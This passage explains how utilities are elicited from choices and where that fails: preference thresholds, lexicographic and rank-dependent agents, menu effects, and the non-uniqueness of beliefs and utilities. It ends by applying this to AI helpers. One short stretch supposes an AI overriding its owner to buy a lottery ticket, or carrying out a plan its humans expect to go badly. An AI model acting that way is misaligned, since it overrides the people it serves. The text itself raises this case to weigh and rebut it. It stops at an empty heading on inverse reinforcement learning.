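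The tiny differences in money from the previous section can form the same kind of chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives another example with 1,000 cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the one before. A person may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and still prefer the first to the last.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave axioms for a class of preferences like these, which mathematicians call semiorders. They amount to a utility function together with a just noticeable difference, which may vary with the level of utility. If the difference is a fixed number $\delta$, then

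$$A \succ B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(A) > u(B) + \delta.$$

So a utility function can describe the agent, but only with a threshold. Benavoli and Azzimonti show how to estimate such a function from the answers of an imaginary person, Alice, who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. She has a preference in 17 comparisons and notices no difference in two. From these 19 answers, they infer that she very probably prefers 20 degrees to 18, a pair she never compared.

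The procedure from the previous section assumes that there is no threshold. Suppose the agent with options at 0, 0.7 and 1.4 judges a lottery by its average inner value and again notices only differences above one unit. The reference lottery $R(p)$ has an average of $1.4p$, which never differs from 0.7 by more than 0.7, so the agent is indifferent between the middle option and every reference lottery. If it may answer "either", it does so at the first question, and the observer records 0.5 and stops. The resulting utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 are in the same proportions as the inner values, but they imply that the agent strictly prefers the top option to the middle one, when it is actually indifferent between them.

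If the observer asked one more question, comparing the middle option with $R(0.6)$, the agent would answer "either" again, which would expose the problem. On a wider scale, the observer could even use the ties. If the worst and best outcomes are at 0 and 10, and an option is at 4, the agent is indifferent between the option and $R(p)$ for every $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5. The midpoint of that range, 0.4, is the option's correct position.

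If the agent has to pick one option every time, its choices can form a cycle even though its preferences don't. It might take 0 over 0.7 and 0.7 over 1.4 without noticing a difference in either pair, and then take 1.4 over 0 because it prefers 1.4. The observer could wrongly conclude from this cycle that no utility function, with or without a threshold, fits the agent.

Small differences can also produce real cycles when options have several qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher George Schumm, in which an agent chooses between boxes that each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. Suppose the agent notices only differences above one unit within each colour, and the inner values are as follows.

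| Box | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because it notices only that box 1 has the better red ornament. It prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ornament, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one. These preferences form a cycle, although the boxes' totals are equal and the agent's preferences within each colour contain no cycle. An observer who finds no cycles when testing one quality at a time can't assume there will be none when the qualities vary together.

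Money can play the same role as the second and third colours. In an example by Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him \$10,000. He always prefers going up a step to staying where he is, but at the top he would give back all \$10 million to return to 0. This complicates the earlier suggestion that the observer add a tiny bonus to detect indifference. The bonus decides each choice between neighbouring settings, as it should if he is indifferent to the pain of one step, but a chain of such bonuses creates a cycle that was not there before.

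### An agent that takes no risk of the worst outcome

The agent that refuses any risk of going without a drink violates continuity. Whether it violates anything else depends on how it ranks all lotteries. Suppose that, of any two lotteries, it prefers the one with the lower chance of getting nothing. If the chances are equal, it prefers the one with the higher average inner value, with coffee at 1, tea at 0.8 and water at 0.3. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

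This ranking is complete and transitive, so it has no cycles. It also satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between their chances of yielding nothing, and the difference between their averages, by the same factor. Neither difference changes sign or disappears, so the agent's choice stays the same.

As the previous section showed, the search for tea's utility converges to 1 for such an agent. The search for water's utility does too, so the utilities of coffee, tea, water and no drink approach 1, 1, 1 and 0. A lottery's expected utility is then the chance of getting any drink. This predicts the agent's choice whenever two lotteries differ in that chance, but it also implies that the agent is indifferent between coffee, tea and water.

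No utility function over lotteries, even an ordinal one, can represent this agent's preferences, although they contain no cycles. Gérard Debreu showed that a standard utility function can't represent lexicographic preferences over bundles of two goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. The same argument works for lotteries over drinks. For each probability $q < 1$ of getting nothing, there is a lottery that otherwise gives coffee and one that otherwise gives water. The agent prefers the coffee lottery, so a function that ranked all lotteries correctly would leave a gap between their two values. Gaps for different $q$ can't overlap, because the agent prefers every lottery with a lower chance of nothing to every lottery with a higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, so each $q$ would need a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between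 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

Two numbers for each outcome, compared in order, would describe this agent exactly, but it is difficult for the observer to discover that one number isn't enough. For any finite list of lotteries, an ordinary expected-utility agent makes all the same choices if it gives "nothing" a sufficiently low utility, such as minus a million. A warning sign can appear when the observer measures the utility of "nothing" using tea and water as anchors. It comes out at −127 or less after seven answers and −1,023 or less after ten, and it keeps falling for as long as the observer keeps asking. An agent that just strongly dislikes going thirsty would look the same for a while, but the measured utility would eventually settle.

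### When utilities do not average

A violation of independence is harder to spot, because the procedure can run without any sign of trouble. Suppose an agent chooses between lotteries over coffee, tea and nothing, with inner values of 1, 0.25 and 0. Instead of weighting these values by their probabilities, it squares the chance of getting at least a given outcome. The step from nothing to tea is worth 0.25 and the step from tea to coffee is worth 0.75, so the agent ranks a lottery $L$ by

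$$V(L) = 0.25 \times P(\text{tea or better})^2 + 0.75 \times P(\text{coffee})^2.$$

The agent ranks all lotteries by one number, $V$, so its preferences are complete and transitive and contain no cycles. They also satisfy continuity, because $V$ changes smoothly with the probabilities.

The agent values the lottery $R(p)$ at $p^2$ and tea at 0.25, so it is indifferent between them at $p = 0.5$. It chooses tea when $p$ is lower and the lottery when $p$ is higher, as an expected-utility agent would. The observer concludes that coffee, tea and nothing have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and uses these numbers to predict a new choice.

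| Lottery | Expected utility from the procedure | The agent's own value |
|---|---|---|
| Half coffee, half tea | 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| 70 per cent coffee, otherwise nothing | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The predicted choice is the first lottery, but the agent takes the second. Measuring the utilities more accurately would not help, because once coffee is set at 1 and getting nothing at 0, any utility function whose averages rank lotteries as this agent does must put tea at 0.5, and that value leads to the wrong prediction.

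The mistake comes from the replacement step in the proof. The agent ranks tea equal to $R(0.5)$, so by independence the observer may replace the tea in "half coffee, half tea" with $R(0.5)$. That gives $R(0.75)$, which this agent values at 0.5625, while it values the original lottery at only 0.4375. The agent actually ranks "half coffee, half tea" equal to about $R(0.66)$.

$V$ ranks every lottery as the agent does, so one could call it a utility function, and the short claim is easier to believe if the term can mean this. But $V$ is not an average of numbers attached to outcomes, and only such an average lets the observer measure each outcome once and then predict choices among all the lotteries that contain it.

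Decision theorists call this way of evaluating lotteries rank-dependent utility, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible results as well as on its probability. List the outcomes from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$, and let $v$ be the inner values and $g$ an increasing function with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$. Then

$$V(L) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[g(P(x_i \text{ or better})) - g(P(\text{better than } x_i))\big]\, v(x_i).$$

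With $g(p) = p$, this is expected utility. With $g(p) = p^2$, the coffee in "half coffee, half tea" has a weight of 0.25 and the tea has a weight of 0.75, so the agent acts as if tea, the worse result, were more likely.

The procedure can't separate the inner values from the function $g$. Suppose an agent that squares probabilities has inner values of 1, 0.64, 0.09 and 0 for coffee, tea, water and nothing. It is indifferent between tea and $R(0.8)$ and between water and $R(0.3)$, because $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and $0.3^2 = 0.09$. An expected-utility agent with utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 would answer every question in the procedure the same way.

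The agent also passes the earlier test, in which the observer offered water against an even chance of tea or nothing. It values that lottery at $0.25 \times 0.64 = 0.16$ and water at 0.09, so it takes the lottery, as predicted. Mixing a lottery with nothing multiplies every chance of a drink by the same factor, and so multiplies $V$ by the square of that factor. Mixing two lotteries with nothing in the same proportion therefore never changes their order. An observer who tests independence only by mixing in the worst outcome will never find that this agent violates it.

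A test that mixes in a good outcome does distinguish the agent that squares probabilities from the expected-utility agent. The observer can offer a choice between "half coffee, half tea" and an 88 per cent chance of coffee. The expected-utility agent takes the first, which it values at 0.90, over the second, at 0.88. The agent that squares probabilities takes the second, which it values at about 0.77, over the first, at 0.73. Li describes independence as often the most controversial of the conditions, partly because of the experiments that began with Maurice Allais.

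### Menus of three or more

So far, each of the observer's questions has offered two options. If the agent's choice from a larger menu depends on what else is available, even a perfect record of its choices from pairs may not predict what it will choose. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) gives the example of someone who chooses apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.

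In another example, from the economist Amartya Sen, a modest person doesn't want to take the largest piece of cake, so they take the second largest. From any two pieces they take the smaller, so the observer infers that they prefer small to medium, medium to large, and small to large. These preferences are transitive and imply that the person will take the small piece when offered all three, but the person takes the medium one.

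Sen identified two conditions that rule this out:

- **Contraction ($\alpha$).** If the agent chooses an option from a menu, it also chooses that option from any smaller menu that includes it.
- **Expansion ($\gamma$).** If the agent chooses an option from each of two menus, it also chooses it from the two menus combined.

Here, an agent chooses an option if it finds that option acceptable, so it may choose several from one menu. The modest person violates contraction because they choose the medium piece from all three but not from the small and medium pieces alone. The program that picks A over B, B over C and C over A also violates contraction if it picks just one option from all three, because whichever option it picks, it would reject that option in one of the pairs.

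Sen proved in 1971 that an agent meets both conditions exactly when there is a preference relation such that, from every menu, the agent chooses the options that nothing else on the menu beats. The observer can then work out this relation from the agent's choices between pairs of options. The relation has no cycles, since a cycle would leave some menu with no unbeaten option. But it need not be transitive, so even an agent that meets both conditions may have no utility function.

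For example, the agent that notices only differences above one unit accepts 0.7 and 1.4 from its three options and rejects 0, because 1.4 beats it. If the observer removes 1.4, the agent accepts both 0 and 0.7. These choices satisfy contraction and expansion but violate a stronger condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if the observer shortens a menu and at least one chosen option remains, the agent must choose exactly those of its earlier choices that are still available, which here means only 0.7. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that the axiom holds exactly when a complete and transitive relation explains the choices. On a finite set, an ordinal utility can represent any such relation.

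Sen did not think violating such conditions has to be irrational. Brandt and Harrenstein agree, and suggest that a violation may only show that the model leaves out something the agent cares about. In the cake example, they propose treating each option as a piece of cake together with the pieces left for others. This explains the modest person's choices, but it also makes the conditions much easier to satisfy. If every option includes a full list of what is left, no option appears on two menus, so neither contraction nor expansion can fail.

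Another defence of conditions like contraction is to apply them only when the agent learns nothing new about the options from a change of menu. Mousse on the menu, for example, might suggest a skilled pastry chef and so make the brownies more attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how far one can identify the cases where the menu is informative without already relying on a condition of the same kind.

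### What the procedure can detect

The table covers the four conditions of the theorem, with the two parts of transitivity on separate lines, and the conditions on menus.

| Condition | What fails without it | Does the procedure reveal the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Some pairs have no ranking for the numbers to match | Not if the agent must always pick one option |
| No cycles of strict preference | No numbers match even the strict preferences | Only if the observer compares every pair of outcomes, and even then not for cycles among lotteries |
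| Transitive indifference | No numbers match both the strict preferences and the ties | Only if the agent may answer "either" and the observer tries several probabilities |
| Continuity | Some outcomes have no usable indifference probability, and there may be no ordinal utility over lotteries | Never for certain, though a range that always extends to 1 is a warning |
| Independence | The procedure returns numbers, but their averages mispredict choices among lotteries | No, the observer needs further questions about lotteries that include intermediate outcomes |
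| Contraction and expansion | Preferences between pairs mispredict choices from larger menus | No, because the procedure offers only two options at a time |

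## Why the elicited function is not unique

Even if an agent meets all the theorem's conditions, more than one utility function predicts its choices. How much these functions can differ depends on what the observer knows. With known odds and unlimited answers, they differ only in their zero point and unit. With a limited number of answers, the observer can only narrow each utility to a range. When the probabilities are the agent's own, the observer may be unable to separate what the agent believes from what it wants.

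### The zero and the unit

With tea and water as anchors, the four drinks had utilities of 1.4, 1, 0 and −0.6, which are twice the original numbers minus 0.6. This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies all utilities by one positive number and adds one constant. If $v(x) = \alpha u(x) + \beta$ for every outcome, with $\alpha > 0$, then for every lottery

$$EU_v(L) = \alpha\, EU_u(L) + \beta,$$

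because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1. The two functions therefore rank all lotteries the same way.

The uniqueness theorem is the converse. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ both rank lotteries as the agent does when we average them, and that the agent prefers $b$, the best outcome, to $w$, the worst. If an outcome $x$ has indifference probability $p$, the agent ranks it equal to $R(p)$, so each function must give the two the same value:

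$$u(x) = p\,u(b) + (1-p)\,u(w), \qquad v(x) = p\,v(b) + (1-p)\,v(w).$$

We can solve the first equation for $p$ and substitute the result into the second:

$$v(x) = v(w) + \frac{v(b) - v(w)}{u(b) - u(w)}\,\big(u(x) - u(w)\big).$$

The fraction is the same for every $x$, and it is positive because both functions give $b$ a higher value than $w$. If we call it $\alpha$ and write $\beta$ for $v(w) - \alpha u(w)$, we have $v(x) = \alpha u(x) + \beta$. When there is no best or worst outcome, the same argument works with two anchors.

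The theorem covers only functions whose averages rank lotteries correctly. For example, squaring each lottery's expected utility leaves the ranking unchanged if no utility is negative, but the result is no longer an average of numbers assigned to outcomes. Squaring the utilities of the outcomes instead changes the ranking. Tea's utility would drop from 0.8 to 0.64, below the expected utility of a 70 per cent chance of coffee, even though the agent prefers the tea.

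Ratios of differences in utility are the same on every permitted scale. Moving from the old scale to the new one doubles the step from tea to coffee from 0.2 to 0.4 and the step from water to tea from 0.5 to 1, so the first step remains 40 per cent of the second. Ratios of the utilities themselves change. Coffee has 1.25 times the utility of tea on the old scale and 1.4 times on the new one. Both ratios are correct, but the baseline is getting nothing on the old scale and getting water on the new one.

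Li illustrates the theorem with holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village, which have utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. The paper gives 5, 3.5 and 1 as a rescaling with a factor of 4 and a constant of 1, but Rome should then be at $4 \times 0.7 + 1 = 3.8$. The error keeps the order of the holidays, which is all that matters for ordinal utility, but it changes preferences between lotteries. Because 3.5 is 62.5 per cent of the way from 1 to 5, an agent with the printed utilities would give up Rome for a 65 per cent chance of Paris and otherwise the village, whereas an agent with the original utilities would need a chance of more than 70 per cent.

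The zero point is arbitrary, because the observer chooses which outcome to put there. A utility of −0.6 for getting nothing means only that the agent ranks it below water, not that going without a drink is bad in any absolute sense. The unit is also arbitrary, so we can't compare utilities between agents. Suppose Anna has the utilities above, while Ben is indifferent between tea and a 40 per cent chance of coffee, so his utility for tea is 0.4. One coffee and one tea are left. If Ben gets the coffee, their utilities add up to 1.8, and if Anna gets it, they add up to 1.4. Multiplying all of Anna's utilities by 10 changes neither person's choices, but the totals become 9 and 10.4, so giving Anna the coffee now produces the higher total.

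If we made everyone's scale run from 0 to 1, we would be assuming that going from the worst outcome to the best matters equally to everyone. The choices do show that Ben would take a bigger risk than Anna to get coffee instead of tea.

### Finitely many answers

After seven questions about each drink, the observer still had a narrow range of possible utilities for tea and another for water. Any pair of numbers from these ranges fits all the answers. Two different pairs can't be rescalings of each other, because the utility of coffee is fixed at 1 and the utility of getting nothing is fixed at 0. The observer can choose a new question that rules out one of the pairs, but infinitely many others will remain.

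More answers might be expected to bring the estimate ever closer to the true function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that the uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an observer already knows the agent's preferences perfectly, but reports the utilities of the four drinks after round $k$ as

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{k}, \quad 1 + \tfrac{0.8}{k}, \quad 1 + \tfrac{0.3}{k}, \quad 1.$$

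Each report is a positive affine transformation of the true utilities, so each predicts every choice correctly. Yet as $k$ grows, all four numbers approach 1, which would be the utilities of an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Chambers and colleagues also hold the overall size of the utilities constant in their version of the example, and the limit is still a constant function. Our procedure prevents this by fixing the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0.

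Their positive results concern acts. An act specifies what the agent gets in each state of the world, such as one prize if it rains and another if it stays dry. Here the prizes are lotteries over sums of money within fixed limits, and the lowest and highest sums have utilities of 0 and 1. The agent must satisfy the expected-utility conditions when it chooses between acts whose lottery doesn't depend on the state. Its preferences over all acts must be complete, transitive, continuous and monotone. Monotone means that one act is at least as good as another if, in every state, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given sum.

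Under these conditions, Chambers and colleagues prove that a suitable sequence of questions recovers the agent's preferences in the limit. The questions eventually compare every pair in a set of acts that comes arbitrarily close to every possible act. After each question, the observer may adopt any continuous, monotone preferences that match all the answers so far, including ties. Preferences chosen this way always converge to the agent's own. The utilities also converge if the observer keeps the ends of the scale fixed.

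Monotonicity matters because it extends each answer to other cases. If the agent chooses one act over another, it must also choose anything better than the first over anything worse than the second. The bisection search for tea relied on the same kind of knowledge, since the observer knew that the agent would prefer a higher chance of coffee. Without a known direction of improvement, estimates that fit every answer could still vary erratically between the points the observer had asked about. This problem arises only with finite data. The paper also proves that two continuous preferences must agree everywhere if they agree on all pairs from such a set of acts.

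Real agents also make mistakes. In a second model, Chambers and colleagues let the agent sometimes pick the worse option, provided its chance of picking the better one stays above some fixed level greater than one half. The observer asks $n$ randomly drawn questions and chooses the utility function that matches the most answers. Each option is a list of $d$ amounts, such as payments in $d$ different states, and its utility is the amount that the agent would find equally good if it got that amount in every position. The method also requires either that utility never changes faster than some fixed rate, or that scaling two options by the same factor never changes which one the agent prefers.

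The estimates then converge to the true function. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error is at most

$$C\left(K\sqrt{\frac{h}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/m},$$

where $C$ and $K$ are constants. The number $h$, called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the observer's class of candidate preferences is. It is the largest number of questions for which the class can fit every possible pattern of answers. If $h$ is infinite, the bound is useless.

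The theorem gives $m = d$ under the first condition and $m = 2d$ under the second, but the printed proof establishes only $m = 2d$ in both cases. With $d = 2$, the observer needs 16 times as many answers to halve the bound if $m = 2$, and 256 times as many if $m = 4$. In the bisection search, where the agent made no mistakes and the observer could choose each question based on the last answer, one more question halved the range.

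### When the probabilities are the agent's own

Agents rarely know the odds outside casinos and laboratories. Suppose an agent chooses between acts that each give it one drink if it rains and another if it stays dry. We can describe the agent as considering the two states equally likely and having its usual utilities. We can also describe it as giving rain a probability of 2/3 and dry weather 1/3, with every drink having 3/4 of its usual utility in the rain and 3/2 in dry weather.

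| Drink | First description, either state | Second description, rain | Second description, dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Tea | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Water | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The act that gives tea if it rains and water if it is dry has expected utility $\frac12 \times 0.8 + \frac12 \times 0.3 = 0.55$ under the first description and $\frac23 \times 0.6 + \frac13 \times 0.45 = 0.55$ under the second. Every other act also has the same expected utility under both, because $\frac23 \times \frac34$ and $\frac13 \times \frac32$ are both 1/2. We therefore cannot tell from choices between such acts which description is right.

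There is nothing special about 2/3. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the general construction. If an agent has probabilities $p(s)$ and a utility function $u$, we can choose any other probabilities $q(s)$, as long as every state has a positive probability under both, and define

$$u_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x).$$

The factors $q(s)$ then cancel in the expected utility of every act. The preferences determine only the product of probability and utility in each state, up to a common unit and a separate constant for each state. The observer can find the ratios of utility differences within each state but can't compare units of utility across states, as if the agent in the rain and the agent in dry weather were two different people.

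Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the classic theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from choices among acts. Savage did not assume a coin with known odds. He required instead that one can divide the possible states finely enough for a change in any single part to be too small to reverse a strict preference. Two of his other conditions limit how preferences may depend on the state:

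- If the agent prefers coffee to tea for certain, it must also prefer coffee to tea as the prize for rain, when the prize for dry weather is the same in both acts.
- If it would rather bet on rain than on dry weather when the prize is coffee, it must also do so when the prize is tea.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler version in 1963, in which each act gives a lottery with known odds in each state, like a bet on a horse race that pays out in tickets for a roulette wheel. The observer can then measure beliefs with a reference lottery. If the agent is indifferent between "coffee if it rains, otherwise nothing" and $R(0.5)$, it apparently gives rain a probability of 0.5. Their conditions include independence for mixtures of acts, and a rule that if one act's lottery is at least as good as another's in every state, the first act must be at least as good overall.

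Under both theorems, the probabilities are unique and the utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, but only among descriptions that use a single utility function for all states. The second description in the table gives rain a probability of 2/3, yet it also makes the agent indifferent between the rain bet and $R(0.5)$. Similarly, Chambers and colleagues recover an agent's beliefs along with its utilities only because their model uses the same utility function in every state.

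Savage's conditions rule out some agents, such as one that prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and the reverse in the sun. But they can't rule out the second description, because they are conditions on choices and both descriptions imply the same choices. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who concludes that using one utility function for all states is a convention with no consequences for choice.

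Even if it is natural to assume that utility is the same in every state, that convention doesn't settle what the agent believes, because the result depends on the currency it is applied to. Baccelli gives an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro in the first state and half a euro in the second, and an agent is indifferent between a dollar in the first state and a dollar in the second. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both states concludes that the agent considers them equally likely. But the agent is also indifferent between one euro in the first state and half a euro in the second, so an observer who assumes that a euro has the same utility in both states concludes that the agent gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

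Ramsey's 1926 method has the same problem. An agent's indifference between his two gambles on the number of stars fits probabilities of 1/2 each, but it also fits 1/3 and 2/3 if the utilities are scaled to match. As Baccelli points out, the choices alone don't show that the agent doesn't care whether the number is even.

Some theorists conclude that choices aren't the only relevant evidence. Robert Nau, whom Baccelli also quotes, thinks that the notion of a true probability makes sense only if we take it as basic and let people report it in words. Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* also treats the question as one about the agent's mind. Two descriptions that fit the same preferences can describe different states of mind. For example, one agent may consider rain twice as likely as dry weather while another considers them equally likely, even if they make the same bets.

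Others look for more informative choices. If the agent can influence which state comes about, its efforts may reveal how it compares the states. Suppose it will get tea whatever the weather. The first description gives it no reason to prefer either kind of weather, but under the second, tea has a utility of 0.6 in the rain and 1.2 in dry weather, so the agent would pay something to make rain less likely. Adding 0.6 to all the utilities in the rain would remove this difference for tea but leave a smaller one for coffee. The method is of little use for beliefs about things the agent can't affect, such as the weather. The economist Jacques Drèze, who developed this approach, accepted the paradoxical conclusion that an agent's probability for an event is precisely defined only if the agent chooses that probability.

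Baccelli argues that influence isn't necessary, because the problem mainly affects agents that maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent always gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever state turns out worse for it and 0.4 to the other. The rate at which it will trade improvements in the rain for improvements in dry weather then changes abruptly at the point where the two states are equally good for it. An observer who finds that point can compare utilities between the states. An observer can therefore learn more from an agent that violates independence than from one that satisfies it. But the weight of 0.6 might express caution as well as belief, and Baccelli still considers the problem embarrassing, as well as more complicated than the literature had supposed.

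There is more ambiguity if the agent also leaves some acts unranked. Nau's *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops both completeness and the state-independence condition from Anscombe and Aumann's theory. Representing the agent's preferences then takes a set of pairs of probabilities and state-dependent utilities, whereas a single pair would be enough if the preferences were complete.

### Ranking propositions

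Savage's observer can attach any prize to any state, including combinations that could never occur. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that doesn't need such offers. His agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The observer asks only about the agent's attitudes given its present beliefs, and so doesn't need to offer it an artificial lottery, like the one between peace in Syria and playing the piano, that would change those beliefs.

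Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, states Jeffrey's central rule. If $A$ and $B$ are incompatible, then the utility of "$A$ or $B$" is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each is if one of them is true:

$$u(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,u(A) + P(B)\,u(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

It follows that "$A$ or $B$" must rank between $A$ and $B$. Ethan Bolker proved a theorem in the other direction. In a talk on *The Logic of Decision*, he presented it as a search for all the preference relations with this averaging property (Bolker 1998). The theorem also needs a condition called impartiality. To test whether an agent considers two equally good propositions equally likely, we can join each of them with "or" to a third proposition that is better or worse, and see whether the results are still equally good. Impartiality requires the answer to be the same whichever third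 proposition we use.

The theorem doesn't yield unique probabilities. If $P$ and $u$ describe an agent, so do

$$P^*(A) = P(A)\,\big(c\,u(A) + d\big), \qquad u^*(A) = \frac{a\,u(A) + b}{c\,u(A) + d},$$

for any numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that meet three conditions. First, $ad - bc$ must be positive. Second, $c\,u(A) + d$ must be positive for every proposition $A$ that the agent considers possible, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Third, $c\,u(T) + d$ must equal 1, where $T$ is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

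To see that the new pair is a legitimate one, note that $P^*(A)$ and $P^*(A)u^*(A)$ are both sums of fixed multiples of $P(A)$ and $P(A)u(A)$. The last two quantities simply add up when we join incompatible propositions, so the new ones do too, and Jeffrey's rule still holds. The ranking is also the same, because

$$u^*(A) - u^*(B) = \frac{(ad - bc)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)}{\big(c\,u(A) + d\big)\big(c\,u(B) + d\big)},$$

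and everything on the right except $u(A) - u(B)$ is positive.

For example, suppose an agent is going on a picnic and considers "the picnic is dry" and "the picnic is wet" equally likely. It assigns them utilities of 1 and −1, respectively. We can take $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1/2$ and $d = 1$.

| Proposition | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picnic is dry | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
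| The picnic is wet | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| The picnic is dry or wet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new description makes the agent an optimist who finds a dry picnic only mildly pleasant and hates a wet one. The agent ranks the three propositions in the same order under both descriptions.

With $c = 0$, the transformation changes only the unit and zero of the utilities and keeps the probabilities the same. The range of the utilities limits the other values $c$ can take. Here the utilities run from −1 to 1, so $c$ can be anything between −1 and 1, and the probability of a dry picnic can be anything between 0 and 1. If the utilities had neither an upper nor a lower bound, only $c = 0$ would keep every probability positive, so the probabilities would be unique. The transformation always preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good propositions, because it multiplies both by the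 same factor.

Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* shows this geometrically. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its utility. We join incompatible propositions by adding their arrows. A proposition's utility is the slope of its arrow, so we can rotate or stretch the whole picture without changing the order of the slopes, provided we don't reflect it and every arrow still points to the right.

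Demski applies a rotation of 30 degrees to a choice between two paths. In Left World, the left path has a utility of 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path has a utility of 0.5 and the left path −0.5. The worlds are equally likely, so the agent should go left, where more is at stake. After the rotation it still prefers to go left, but its beliefs look very strange, because it seems to treat its own choice as evidence about which world it is in. If all four combinations of world and path start out equally likely, the probability of Left World after the rotation is about 25 per cent if the agent goes left and 69 per cent if it goes right.

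When a commenter asked how such a correlation could arise, Demski agreed that it was peculiar but said that it followed from the axioms. Savage's axioms rule it out, which Demski regards as cheating. Another commenter doubted that we should call the horizontal coordinate a probability if we started only from preferences. A third preferred to justify probabilities first, by conditions on rational belief, and then bring in preferences. Joyce (1999) similarly proves a theorem, modelled on Bolker's, that starts from both probability and preference instead of deriving one from the other. This removes the ambiguity if the observer can independently find out what the agent considers likely.

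### A helper that does not separate the two

An observer who only wants to predict choices can use any of these descriptions. The differences matter when someone combines one agent's utilities with another's beliefs. A doctor might do this when choosing a treatment that suits a patient's wishes, and an AI system does it when it learns what a person wants and then acts on its own view of the facts.

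Suppose a robot has to decide whether to arrange the picnic, and staying at home has a utility of 0. Under either description, the person is indifferent between the picnic and staying at home. The robot has seen a better forecast and puts the chance of dry weather at 60 per cent. With the first utilities, the picnic has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2$, so the robot should arrange it. With the second, the expected utility is $0.6 \times \frac23 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.4$, so the robot should not. The person's preferences don't determine which decision is right.

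In *Policy Alignment*, Demski argues that a helper can avoid this problem by not separating beliefs from utilities. Human irrationality aside, a person wants a helper to do what they would prefer it to do. The helper should therefore choose the action with the highest expected utility by the person's own probabilities and utilities. The transformation never changes which action that is, so the helper only has to learn the probabilities and utilities in combination. Demski gives the example of an agent that seems to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. It may consider a world without love extremely unlikely, or it may not care what happens in such a world. A helper trying to act as this agent would wish doesn't need to find out which.

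The two kinds of helper act differently when the humans and the AI system disagree about the facts. Suppose the system expects a plan to go very well by human standards, the humans expect it to go very badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. A system that combines human utilities with its own beliefs will carry out the plan, but one that follows Demski's proposal will not, unless it has misjudged what the humans believe or want.

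The obvious objection is that people's beliefs are often poor. A commenter pointed out that a system that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would object. Demski replied that this depends on whether the owner trusts the system's beliefs about lotteries. If so, the owner will approve of a policy of buying tickets when the system is confident. Otherwise, the owner has no reason to want the ticket. The system may also rely on any source that the person trusts more than themselves, and search for plans that the person would never have thought of. This answers only part of the objection, because the system still can't act on knowledge that the person has no reason to trust. Demski accepts that consequence.

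The same commenter suggested that beliefs and utilities must be different things, because new information changes an ideal agent's probabilities but not its utilities. This is true, but it doesn't help the observer choose between the descriptions. If the agent learns that a proposition is true and updates in the standard way, the probabilities change in both descriptions while the utilities of fully specified outcomes stay the same, and the descriptions still agree on every choice.

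Wei Dai thought the answer depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, a more intelligent system should work out and use the correct ones. If they express how much a person cares about each possible world, the system should perhaps use the person's own. Demski replied that a person who is unsure about this would want a helper to look for philosophical arguments and take them into account, but admitted that this didn't fully settle the matter.

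## When the policy can only be watched, not questioned

The observer in the earlier sections could offer the agent any pair of options at any odds. A robot learning from a person at work, or someone studying an animal, can often only watch. They see the agent choose among whatever its surroundings offer, and each act shows only that the agent chose it over the others available at that moment.

Suppose an observer watches a cat that spends each hour in either the hall or the kitchen and can stay or move at the start of each hour. It always goes to the kitchen and stays there. If the value of an hour depends only on the room, the kitchen must be at least as good for the cat as the hall. The observer will learn nothing more however long they watch. They can't find out how much better the kitchen is, because the cat never faces a lottery, where chance decides which room it ends up in.

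### Inverse reinforcement learning

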